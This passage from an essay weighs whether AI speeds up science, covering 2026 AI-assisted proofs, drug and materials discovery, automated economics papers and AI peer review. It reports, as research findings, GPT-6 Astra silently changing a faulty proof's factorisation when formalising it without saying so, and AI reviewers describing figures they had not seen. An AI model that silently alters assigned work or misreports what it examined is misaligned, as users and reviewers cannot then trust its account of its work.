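His detailed case is about biology. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a technique for measuring or changing living things, such as gene editing or a new type of microscope. He thinks having more talented researchers could make these discoveries at least ten times as frequent. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for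 example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Since many discoveries don't depend on one another, researchers could pursue them at the same time. He concludes that powerful AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

Jones describes the microscope as a nearly perfect machine that left biology with plenty of bottlenecks, while Amodei counts it among the discoveries that removed them. These views are compatible, because a new instrument can open up a field and leave it with a new set of slow tasks. The speed of research depends on how quickly the next instrument arrives, which Jones's model does not address.

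Amodei's evidence for a tenfold rate is weak. The same people may make repeated discoveries because an early success brings them funding and good students. Some of the 25 years it took to turn CRISPR into a gene-editing tool were spent on experiments to find out what it did in bacteria, so the connection that others missed is easier to see now than it was then. He has also chosen his examples from discoveries that worked. For each of them, many equally clever ideas may have failed in the laboratory, and producing clever ideas faster would also produce more of these failures.

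He stops at about tenfold because experiments and new equipment take time, and researchers need several rounds of them to learn things they can't deduce. So he is very sceptical that anyone could get 100 years of progress in a single year, although he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. These views are consistent if each line of research has a fixed delay but the number of lines can grow, as in the laboratory that used its spare money to run more projects side by side.

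Clinical trials are the most obvious obstacle to Amodei's forecast. He argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. Trials of more effective drugs can indeed be smaller. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 1,600 patients in each group to detect that a drug raises survival from 50 to 55 percent, but only about 20 if it raises survival to 90 percent. Amodei cites the COVID-19 vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months, and thinks a year per drug is realistic for treatments that work very well. But even a small trial can take years. If a disease takes ten years to develop, a trial of a preventive treatment has to last about that long unless doctors have an early sign to measure. Amodei recognizes this problem for drugs against ageing and hopes for reliable biological markers, but researchers would first have to show that a marker predicts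 how long people live.

In Jones's terms, a tenfold speed-up at θ = −1 requires AI to improve tasks that now take at least 68 percent of spending. Amodei meets this condition almost by assumption, since his AI would "perform, direct, and improve upon nearly everything biologists do". But directing lab work is different from performing it, because a technician pipettes no faster when instructed by an AI than by a professor. Unless robots take over that work, the forecast depends on AI choosing experiments so well that biologists need far fewer of them. Jones, by contrast, concludes that the same imagined AI, a data centre full of geniuses, will not speed up progress tenfold if θ is −1 and more than half of human research tasks can't be done on a computer.

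### What to measure

Jones proposes that researchers list the tasks in a particular field and record what people and AI each achieve per dollar on every task. PaperBench, a 2025 test in which AI systems try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, comes close to this. It divides the papers into 8,316 tasks that people can grade separately, and the best system completed 21 percent of them. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the method is now more useful than the score. The test also leaves out the work of deciding what is worth studying.

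Ordinary benchmarks give a misleading picture because they report an arithmetic average of correct answers. A score of 98 percent is excellent on an examination, but if a project has 50 steps that all have to work, and an AI has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at each, the project succeeds only 36 percent of the time. Checking the steps raises the odds but adds another task, which becomes another bottleneck if people have to do it.

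Researchers could estimate θ for machines by giving randomly chosen laboratories a near-perfect tool for one task and comparing their finished results with those of other laboratories. For a task that takes 10 percent of spending, the laboratories with the tool should produce about 11 percent more if the slowest task alone limits output, 23 percent more at θ = −1, and 37 percent more at θ = −1/2. Distinguishing these cases would take many laboratories and several years, because the researchers would have to count cures or working materials rather than drafts.

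Laboratory budgets would be an easier way to check this. If θ is below zero, the share of spending that goes to machines should fall as the machines get better at the same tasks, because money moves to whatever is still slow. A rising share would suggest that bottlenecks are weaker than Jones believes, provided that the machines had not taken on more tasks.

Neither measurement would test Amodei's claim that intelligence finds ways around bottlenecks. That would require following the same kind of project over several years as AI improved, and counting the experiments behind each success and the months each one took. If drug developers who needed 1,000 tests in 2024 needed 50 in 2028, and had replaced half of their animal studies with simulations, Jones's list of tasks would be out of date and his ceilings too low. If the analysis took minutes but the number of tests had hardly changed, his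 ceilings would look about right.

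## What AI has contributed to research so far

Mathematics rarely requires the slow experiments that Jones and Amodei disagree about. In the second half of 2026, AI systems produced mathematical proofs that would have made any human mathematician famous. Their record in biology, materials science and machine learning is more mixed. Developers announced most of these results themselves, so it matters a lot who else has checked them and what other researchers have done with them.

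### How a computer checks a proof

Many of the recent proofs are written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. A small program called the kernel does the checking, and it can have bugs. But programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. If a proof passes, the statement at the top of the file is almost certainly true.

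A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians wanted to solve. Lean also checks only the code, not any accompanying paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, a faulty proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. Asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the code, although the written proof was still wrong.

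### The Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom catalogues the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In September 2026 he listed 1,217, of which 652 were unsolved. Some are central to whole subfields, while others are open mainly because nobody has tried very hard to solve them. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of them (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In fact the model had found solutions that mathematicians had already published.

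Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has since run a much better test. According to its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom chose 68 unsolved problems that he considered difficult and significant. A human's solution to any of them would have to merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each AI model got one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no internet access, and had to write its answer in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. Four other models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none.

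Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, and it solved five problems at least once.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

These costs, which look small for research of this standard, exclude the failed attempts. Astra also made 172 attempts on the other problems and solved none of them. All the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. That is many times what the successful attempts cost, but still far less than a mathematician's salary for the years that such a problem can take.

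Having to write proofs in Lean probably lowered the scores. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, its written proof took 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite. A model might therefore find the right argument for one of Bloom's problems but run out of money before formalising it.

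According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October. The count includes any solution, human or machine, but many came from a single OpenAI release that month. Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before September, so the pace rose in the autumn.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and engineers use them to design aircraft. They treat a fluid as a continuous substance rather than a collection of molecules. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether the speed of a flow that starts smoothly can grow without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

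On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that smooth solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits the proof to a group of about 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model. The agents found it 88 hours after the first of them started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize it in the proof assistant Lean. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official problem allows. An OpenAI researcher estimated the computing cost at several million dollars.

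OpenAI's staff also shaped the search. They started on 1 September after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They told some groups of agents to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. After about a hundred agents solved a related problem about frictionless fluids, the staff moved agents from other Millennium problems and showed them that solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others, including the group that found the proof.

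The agents also had a human strategy to build on. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) traces it to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had constructed breakdowns from an infinite sequence of well-behaved layers. Their method required a non-smooth outside force, a defect the AI-assisted teams had to remove. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two men the heroes of the story.

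Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working along the same lines with several AI models, and announced solutions to closely related problems twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI had benefited from the work he and Alpöge did with its models. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release, though it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use had helped to improve its models. The agents took a step that experts had not managed, but experts were already close, so the result is little evidence of how the agents would do on a problem where nobody had found a promising approach.

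Lean gives good reason to believe the theorem, but Bastounis and colleagues found that the written proof differs from the code. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The Lean version proves a weaker bound that needs five. Elsewhere the code reaches a different bound by a different argument. They conclude that the Lean check can't show that the paper is right, though they don't claim that it is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen himself thinks the code contains a solution.

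The proof had made little difference by the end of September. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the 166-page manuscript but could hardly read it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing". The proof has no immediate practical use, because real fluids consist of molecules and cannot reach infinite speed. Buckmaster expects deeper insight into the equations to yield new tools for modelling turbulence, but gaining that insight would require understanding the proof.

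### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of results in most areas of mathematics. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science and a claimed answer to a question about operator algebras open since the 1940s.

If OpenAI's account is right, people contributed less to these results than to the Navier–Stokes proof. The company told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from one agent answering one prompt. It put the average computing effort at about three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. However, it did not publish the prompts, and outsiders can't use the model. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who advises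 treating claims about single prompts as unverified until other people can repeat the results.

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, but dividing 372 by 4,000 would not give a reliable success rate. One family can contain several results, and International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company published only the results it judged significant enough. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how difficult the problems were.

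OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results have a Lean version, while the rest have only a written argument.

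Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low error rate, but it counts only the errors found in one day. The unformalised papers are also the slowest to check, because people have to read them. One mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) looked up the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately. If many of the papers are this hard to understand, the number of results that mathematicians can use will grow much more slowly than the number of manuscripts.

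### Yang–Mills theory and the Riemann hypothesis

Later in October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. This solves half of another Millennium problem. A committee of five outside physicists accepted the result on 10 November, after checking that the Lean code addressed the right question. The committee did "not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not yet released, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

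Edward Witten, who helped to write the official statement of the problem, called the proof a very important milestone but doubted that it would change how physicists work, since they already trust the theory because its predictions match experiments so well. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten believes that ten researchers like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. This is close to what Bostrom and Amodei expect from copies of a machine researcher, because the promising approach was known but there weren't enough skilled people to follow it. Witten thinks the other half of the problem, for which no such approach exists, is still far from a solution.

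The Riemann hypothesis is more famous than either of these. It dates from 1859 and concerns how far the number of primes strays from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and an internal version of Claude had proved it. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026), Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood, and Claude then supplied key steps, some in areas where he was not an expert. He warned that his own summary of those parts "might make zero sense".

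The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code. Both the organisation that develops Lean and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintains Lean's standard library, certified it the next day. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools also confirmed that the theorem matched the library's statement of the hypothesis. Researchers at Anthropic then used Claude to cut the code to about 76,000 lines, and Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the result. Rubinstein has also begun an account for human readers, which Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes as 265 pages long with several steps still missing.

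The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the strongest independently confirmed result that AI has helped to produce in any field. People had named the problem in advance as a test of advanced AI, according to a comment by Yudkowsky reproduced in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. This answers a reasonable suspicion about earlier results, that a company could try its model on many famous problems and announce only the ones that suited it. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* notes that the proof also immediately establishes many published results that had assumed the hypothesis.

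On the same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can break down with no outside force. By late November, nobody outside their team had reported checking it, and they had not published a numerical certificate that the proof needs.

### Proteins and drugs

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the structures of proteins from their chemical sequences. A 2020 contest tested it on proteins whose structures laboratories had worked out but not yet published, and its predictions were often about as accurate as the experiments. By 2022 its developers had put more than 200 million predicted structures online, roughly a thousand times as many as scientists had determined by experiment. Two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

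AlphaFold seems to have led to more laboratory work. The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation policy, reported in 2025 that scientists who used AlphaFold submitted over 40 percent more new experimental structures. This is plausible because a rough prediction makes experimental data easier to interpret. But laboratories that adopt new tools early may be more productive anyway, so the figure probably overstates AlphaFold's contribution.

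AlphaFold has done less to speed up drug development, because researchers cannot tell from a protein's shape whether blocking it will help a patient. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) found that 80 to 90 percent of drugs discovered with AI passed the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, well above the historical average. In the second phase, which tests whether a drug works, about 40 percent passed, much the same as for other drugs, though only a few had got that far. If this pattern holds, AI is helping researchers design better molecules but not yet choose better targets for them.

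The company Insilico Medicine used AI to propose the protein target for rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, and to help design the molecule. In a trial whose results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air after twelve weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out about 20 millilitres less. The trial had only 71 patients in four groups, so a much larger one would have to confirm the benefit.

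Claims about discoveries are hard to assess when people and machines share the work. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen then told *The New York Times* that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude may have contributed a useful step to a discovery that was already largely under way. A proof checked in Lean would not settle this kind of dispute, which is about who knew what beforehand.

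### New materials

Google DeepMind used its GNoME system to search for new crystals. A neural network proposed and ranked candidates, and conventional physics calculations checked their stability. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Merchant, Batzner and colleagues reported 2.2 million structures that looked stable compared with previously known materials, including about 380,000 stable enough to be good candidates for laboratories to make. Other scientists had independently made 736 of the structures, which is decent evidence that the predictions were realistic.

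The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's list of predicted crystals in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were minor variations on known materials, and others contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. The chemists also objected to calling a predicted crystal a material before anyone had shown that it had a function. GNoME produced a large number of candidates, but not hundreds of thousands of discoveries that a battery engineer would recognise as such.

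In May 2025 MIT disavowed a paper on how AI tools affect scientists' work, saying that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by an MIT doctoral student, described 1,018 scientists at a large American company who received an AI tool at randomly chosen times. The paper claimed that those with the tool discovered 44 percent more materials and filed 39 percent more patents. For a few months this seemed to be excellent evidence, and leading economists praised the paper.

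The paper should therefore not count as evidence for or against AI. Anyone who raised their estimate of AI's effect on research because of the paper should undo that change. Its results were what many people hoped to find, which may be why they spread so widely before anyone established whether the data were real.

### Machine learning research by agents

AI agents can run machine learning experiments themselves, since these consist of writing code and training models. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers and compared their work with that of the original researchers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

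The experiment covered only two projects, and researchers may judge work harshly when it answers their own question differently. But they also knew the questions better than any other judge could. The results suggest that an agent can complete a research project from start to finish and still not satisfy an expert. Developers publish much more favourable figures for AI's contribution to their own research, but those figures don't measure the same thing.

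### Does progress depend on checking by computer?

Jones's model predicts the largest speed-ups in fields where people do nearly everything on a computer, which include mathematics. Unlike biology, mathematics also needs no physical experiments, and software can check its proofs. Machine learning needs no physical experiments either, but its results are often harder to check, since no program can decide whether a finding is interesting or an experiment answers the right question. If avoiding physical experiments were enough, the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study should have done better. Automatic checking therefore seems to matter separately, although two rejected projects are too few to establish this.

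A computer check also helps only with the quality that it measures. GNoME could check stability, and it produced an enormous number of stable candidates, but chemists had to judge whether they were new and useful. Lean can check whether a theorem is true, but not whether the proof teaches anyone anything. As a result, AI systems have produced true theorems much faster than mathematicians can digest them. Even in mathematics, people still do the work that no program can grade, and this is starting to slow down the rest.

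Mathematics might also be ahead because it has received more resources and attention. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on one problem, and few biologists have been offered 10,000 agents. Solving a Millennium problem also brings more publicity than slightly improving an enzyme assay. A fair comparison would give several fields similar resources and count the failures in each, as Epoch AI did for the Erdős problems.

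Results in mathematics can also be checked sooner. Lean users certified the Riemann proof in a day, whereas a new drug usually spends years in trials. The drugs with trial results by 2026 came from AI systems several generations older than those that proved the theorems. A medicine designed by the best models of 2026 may not reach patients until the 2030s, so for several years progress in medicine would look slower than in mathematics even if AI were equally good at both.

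## More research output and more knowledge

OpenAI released its 722 mathematical manuscripts far faster than mathematicians could read them. Whether such a release counts as progress depends on whether one measures progress by papers, findings or understanding. A paper reports research. A finding is a claim that is both new and true. Understanding means knowing why a finding holds and what follows from it, so that people can tell what to expect in cases nobody has studied yet.

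The number of papers can grow without any growth in understanding. Penn State reports that the finance professors Robert Novy-Marx and Mihail Velikov used AI to produce nearly 400 complete papers, including the hypotheses, in about 12 hours. Suppose a system like theirs finds that firms with shrinking inventories have rising share prices a year later, and writes four papers about it, each with a different explanation, such as good management or extra risk. The four papers contain at most one finding, since the pattern may be a coincidence. Even if it is real, nobody can say whether it will survive a recession without knowing which explanation is right.

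Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett warned in *Nature* in 2024 that AI could bring a phase of science in which "we produce more but understand less" (quoted in Mind Matters, *If AI Speeds Up Science, Does It Risk Squashing Some Parts?*, 2024).

### The case that AI could slow science

*Could AI slow science?*, a July 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, gives the fullest version of this worry. It starts from the claim that output has grown faster than progress for decades. Scientists published about 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900. Progress can't be measured directly, so Narayanan and Kapoor rely on several rough measures. When Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s, they rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, despite the enormous growth in funding and staff. Matt Clancy found that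 about 90 percent of the discoveries behind the 1970 Nobel prizes were less than 20 years old, but by 2015 only half were. Important discoveries may have become rarer, or scientists may take longer to recognise them. These measures show fairly well that progress has lagged behind the number of papers, but Narayanan and Kapoor admit that it is less clear whether progress itself has slowed.

Narayanan and Kapoor then argue that the sheer number of papers is partly responsible for the slowdown. A scientist can read only so many, and in a crowded field people rely on the famous ones, so a new idea is less likely to catch on. Universities also hire and promote people by counting papers, which makes a safe project better for a career than a risky one. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the rival explanation, that the easy discoveries are running out, because new fields such as genetics and computer science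 keep supplying more. This is the weakest step in their argument, because old fields tend to be both crowded and short of easy problems, so crowding could accompany a slowdown without causing it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI makes papers easier to produce, but that checking results, absorbing them and choosing good questions were already the bottlenecks. They compare producing more papers to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay.

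A bottleneck by itself limits the gains from extra papers but doesn't reduce the number that get through. To conclude that AI would slow science, one has to show that the extra papers do harm, which they can by using up reviewers' time. Suppose reviewers can check 1,000 papers a year, and scientists submit 1,000, of which 500 are sound. All 500 get through. Then AI triples submissions to 3,000, of which 750 are sound. If reviewers still check 1,000, picked at random, only about 250 sound papers get through, half as many as before, even though scientists wrote 50% more of them.

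Narayanan and Kapoor also describe harms that better reviewing would not prevent. Astronomers who believed that the planets circle the Earth predicted planetary positions very accurately, because they added another small circle to the model whenever it went wrong. AI is good at prediction, so it could keep a false theory useful for longer. Their other example is William Thurston, a mathematician who proved the main theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, but wrote them up in a way that few people could follow. Graduate students heard that he was solving all the field's remaining problems and stayed away. Within a few years fewer people understood the subject, even though his theorems were true, and Thurston later thought that neighbouring areas had suffered as a result.

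Narayanan and Kapoor accept that understanding matters less in fields such as weather forecasting, where people mainly want the right answer. A reader who commented on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay raised a bigger objection: the essay concerns AI much like the language models of July 2025, while AI companies' forecasts concern very different future systems. The objection is fair, because a machine researcher that could check results, absorb them and choose questions would ease the bottleneck the essay describes. Jeff Clune, who helped create an automated research system called the AI Scientist, told Scientific American that he expects "a lot of slop and garbage" in the very short term and rapid scientific advances later. His forecast and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument could both be right, since they may apply to different years.

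### Does AI narrow what scientists study?

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature* in 2026 by Hao, Xu and colleagues, examines AI's effects on science as a whole. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It leaves out computer science and mathematics, where much of the research develops AI methods instead of applying them.

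The researchers trained a language model to identify papers that used AI, based on their titles and abstracts. It agreed well with human experts, scoring 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed papers and false alarms. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75 percent of the total.

Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

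To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues represented each paper's title and abstract as a point in a space where similar papers lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same field, measured how far the most distant paper in each batch lay from the batch's centre, and repeated this 1,000 times. The typical distance was 4.63 percent shorter for AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22 percent less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues take this as a sign that many people are working on the same popular problems without building on each other's results.

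Hao and colleagues conclude that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics that scientists study, but their comparison doesn't establish this. They compared AI papers with other papers, not science with AI against science without it, and any batch of papers that share a method will probably be narrower than a mixed batch. If AI papers are added to the others, science as a whole loses topics only if scientists abandon them to work where AI is useful. Scientists could well be doing so, since Hao and colleagues found that AI work is concentrated where data are plentiful, but the study didn't measure whether they are.

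It is also unclear how much of the gain to individuals comes from AI. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they say they can't fully establish cause. Ambitious scientists in rich laboratories may adopt new tools first. The study's analysis of careers could also exaggerate the gain, because it counts anyone with at least one AI paper as an AI user. If 1 percent of papers used AI by chance, a scientist with 30 papers would have a 26 percent chance of qualifying, and a scientist with three papers a 3 percent chance. Prolific scientists would then be more likely to be counted as AI users even if AI did nothing for them.

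Most of the data also predate chatbots, and the method misses any use of AI that isn't apparent from the title and abstract. TecnoAndroid's *Peer review e intelligenza artificiale* describes a 2025 *Science* analysis of more than two million preprints (papers posted before peer review). After ChatGPT appeared, output rose by 24 to 89 percent, depending on the field, among authors who seemed to be using AI to write. Part of this rise is harmless or even beneficial, because scientists who aren't native English speakers can now write up good work more easily.

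### A thousand automated economics papers

The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott runs a project at the University of Zurich called Autonomous Policy Evaluation, or APE, that uses AI to produce entire economics papers. According to Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE*, an AI coding agent generates a question about a policy, downloads public data, runs the analysis and writes the paper, and other models review the work. One of the papers concluded that Switzerland's ban on second homes had substantially reduced investment in construction.

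Yanagizawa-Drott and a colleague, Olaf Willner, had an AI verifier check 1,000 of the papers. It found mistakes in every one, and severe mistakes in 842, according to an *Economist* article that Hindustan Times reprinted. Some of these errors invalidated the main result. For a rough comparison, *The Economist* worked with Refine, a company that checks research papers with AI, on a random sample of 100 papers that the five leading economics journals had accepted in the first nine months of 2026. Refine flagged 4,158 issues, and about one paper in ten had a grave error.

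The two error rates are not directly comparable, so they don't show that machines make serious errors eight times as often as economists. The human papers had passed peer review at some of the most selective journals in the field, whereas the APE papers had passed only the project's own automated reviews. The checks also differed, since Refine used several AI models and a human reviewer also looked for serious errors and may have discarded false alarms. No one has shown that "severe" in one exercise means the same as "grave" in the other. Refine also flagged about 42 issues per accepted paper, so hardly any human paper would count as free of error either. A fair test would use one checker and one definition of a serious error on both APE papers and human-written working papers that no journal had yet accepted.

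Still, the APE papers are probably much worse. The project itself warns people not to base policy on them.

*The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compared 912 APE papers with 41 human ones and traced most of the gap in quality to the ideas rather than the execution. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that choosing questions is a scarce step. The finding is hard to reconcile with 842 severe errors. One possible explanation is that a paper can look well executed to anyone who doesn't rerun the analysis. In another study in the *Economist* article, Michele Zampa had an AI referee grade 981 AI papers and 41 human ones. The AI papers did better in fields with a large existing literature, while the human papers did equally well across fields.

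Easier analysis also makes each paper harder to check. When there is no real effect, about one test in twenty will look statistically significant by the usual standard. An AI agent that tries 200 versions of an analysis will therefore get about ten false positives on average, and it may report only one. Readers can guard against this by checking whether the result holds up under changes to the data and methods. Nic Fishman and Gabriel Sekeres calculate that a paper by a human author needs about 50 such checks, while one by an AI agent needs about 7,000. If they are right, the work of checking grows much faster than the number of papers.

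### The load on reviewers

Monthly submissions to arXiv, the preprint server where most physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post their papers, rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 26,646 a year later and 40,363 in September 2026, according to RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*. Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026) puts the number of volunteer moderators at between 150 and 300, so each would have to look at four to nine papers a day. arXiv now limits each person to two submissions a month, which protects the moderators but applies regardless of a paper's quality.

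Journals have similar trouble. The bioinformatician Stephen Turner writes in *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (2026) that a journal rejected his paper unread because it had no capacity for review. The *Journal of Political Economy* will raise its submission fee to as much as $500 in 2027 to discourage poor papers. *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), an article in *Science*, argues that careful human checking of AI-generated papers is making publishing slower and more expensive.

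Some reviewers have responded by using AI themselves. The publisher Frontiers surveyed about 1,600 researchers, and more than half said they used AI when reviewing. Two Italian researchers told TecnoAndroid that they had received two identical reviews of the same paper, presumably because both reviewers had used the same model. The journal's editor agreed to look for new reviewers.

### How well AI finds errors

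AI could also relieve the load, and human checking has not been very reliable. In the SCORE project, researchers reanalysed the data in 143 papers using the original authors' code. The New York Times (2026) reports that about 9 percent of the results came out completely different and another 14 percent were only roughly the same. Ben Golub, who co-founded Refine, says that it finds problems in at least a third of papers that referees at top journals have already reviewed (Marginal Revolution's *Is AI currently helping economic research?* (2026)). He has a product to sell, but several leading economics journals are trying it.

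*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested how well AI systems find errors by planting 100 of them in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, because they tended to miss different errors. The seven that they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information, which makes sense because a checker needs information about what a paper should contain to detect that something is missing. Litvak didn't count false alarms.

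Other tests of AI reviewers with planted errors have had mixed results. Teo, Yamada and Kotyan (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, report that their system was good at finding contradictions they had inserted into conference papers. But in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), AI reviewers missed errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not seen. The choice of model could explain much of the difference. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), three leading models with identical instructions differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they caught, so a journal that picks a weak model could get little benefit from it.

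Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, Toda (2026) gave leading models published theory papers he knew contained mistakes, asked them to check the main result, and challenged their answers. No model found a true error without a lot of guidance from him. The best model sometimes produced a counterexample or a corrected proof, and he thinks a competent economist working with such a model can outperform current peer review.

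The results for data and code are more encouraging. The economist Michael Wiebe found errors that undermined the conclusions of a published study. When he gave the materials to two versions of ChatGPT and to Refine, they caught several of the errors, including a key coding error, according to City Journal. Benjamin Kohler and colleagues had AI reproduce 48 social-science papers from the raw data and a description of the method. When the results differed from the published ones, the AI and the original authors were at fault about equally often, and with better models the fault was more often the authors'.

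But Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, found that AI working largely on its own reproduced only 37 percent of results. People who used AI as an assistant did no better than people without it and caught fewer major errors, perhaps because they trusted the AI too much. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that even a 37 percent rate could be useful for papers nobody would otherwise check.

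*Just Ask the Model* reports that GPT-5 Pro's ratings of 60 working papers agreed with experts' ratings about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Such ratings could help an editor decide what to read first, but a model whose ratings match the experts' can still miss the same mistakes they missed.

### When checking can keep pace

An imperfect AI checker can still be useful. In the earlier example, 750 of the 3,000 submissions are sound, and reviewers can check 1,000. An AI system could first discard the papers it judges unsound.

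| Unsound papers discarded | Sound papers wrongly discarded | Papers left for reviewers | Sound papers that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3,000 | 250 |
| 30% | 10% | 2,250 | 300 |
| 80% | 10% | 1,125 | 600 |
| 80% | 40% | 900 | 450 |

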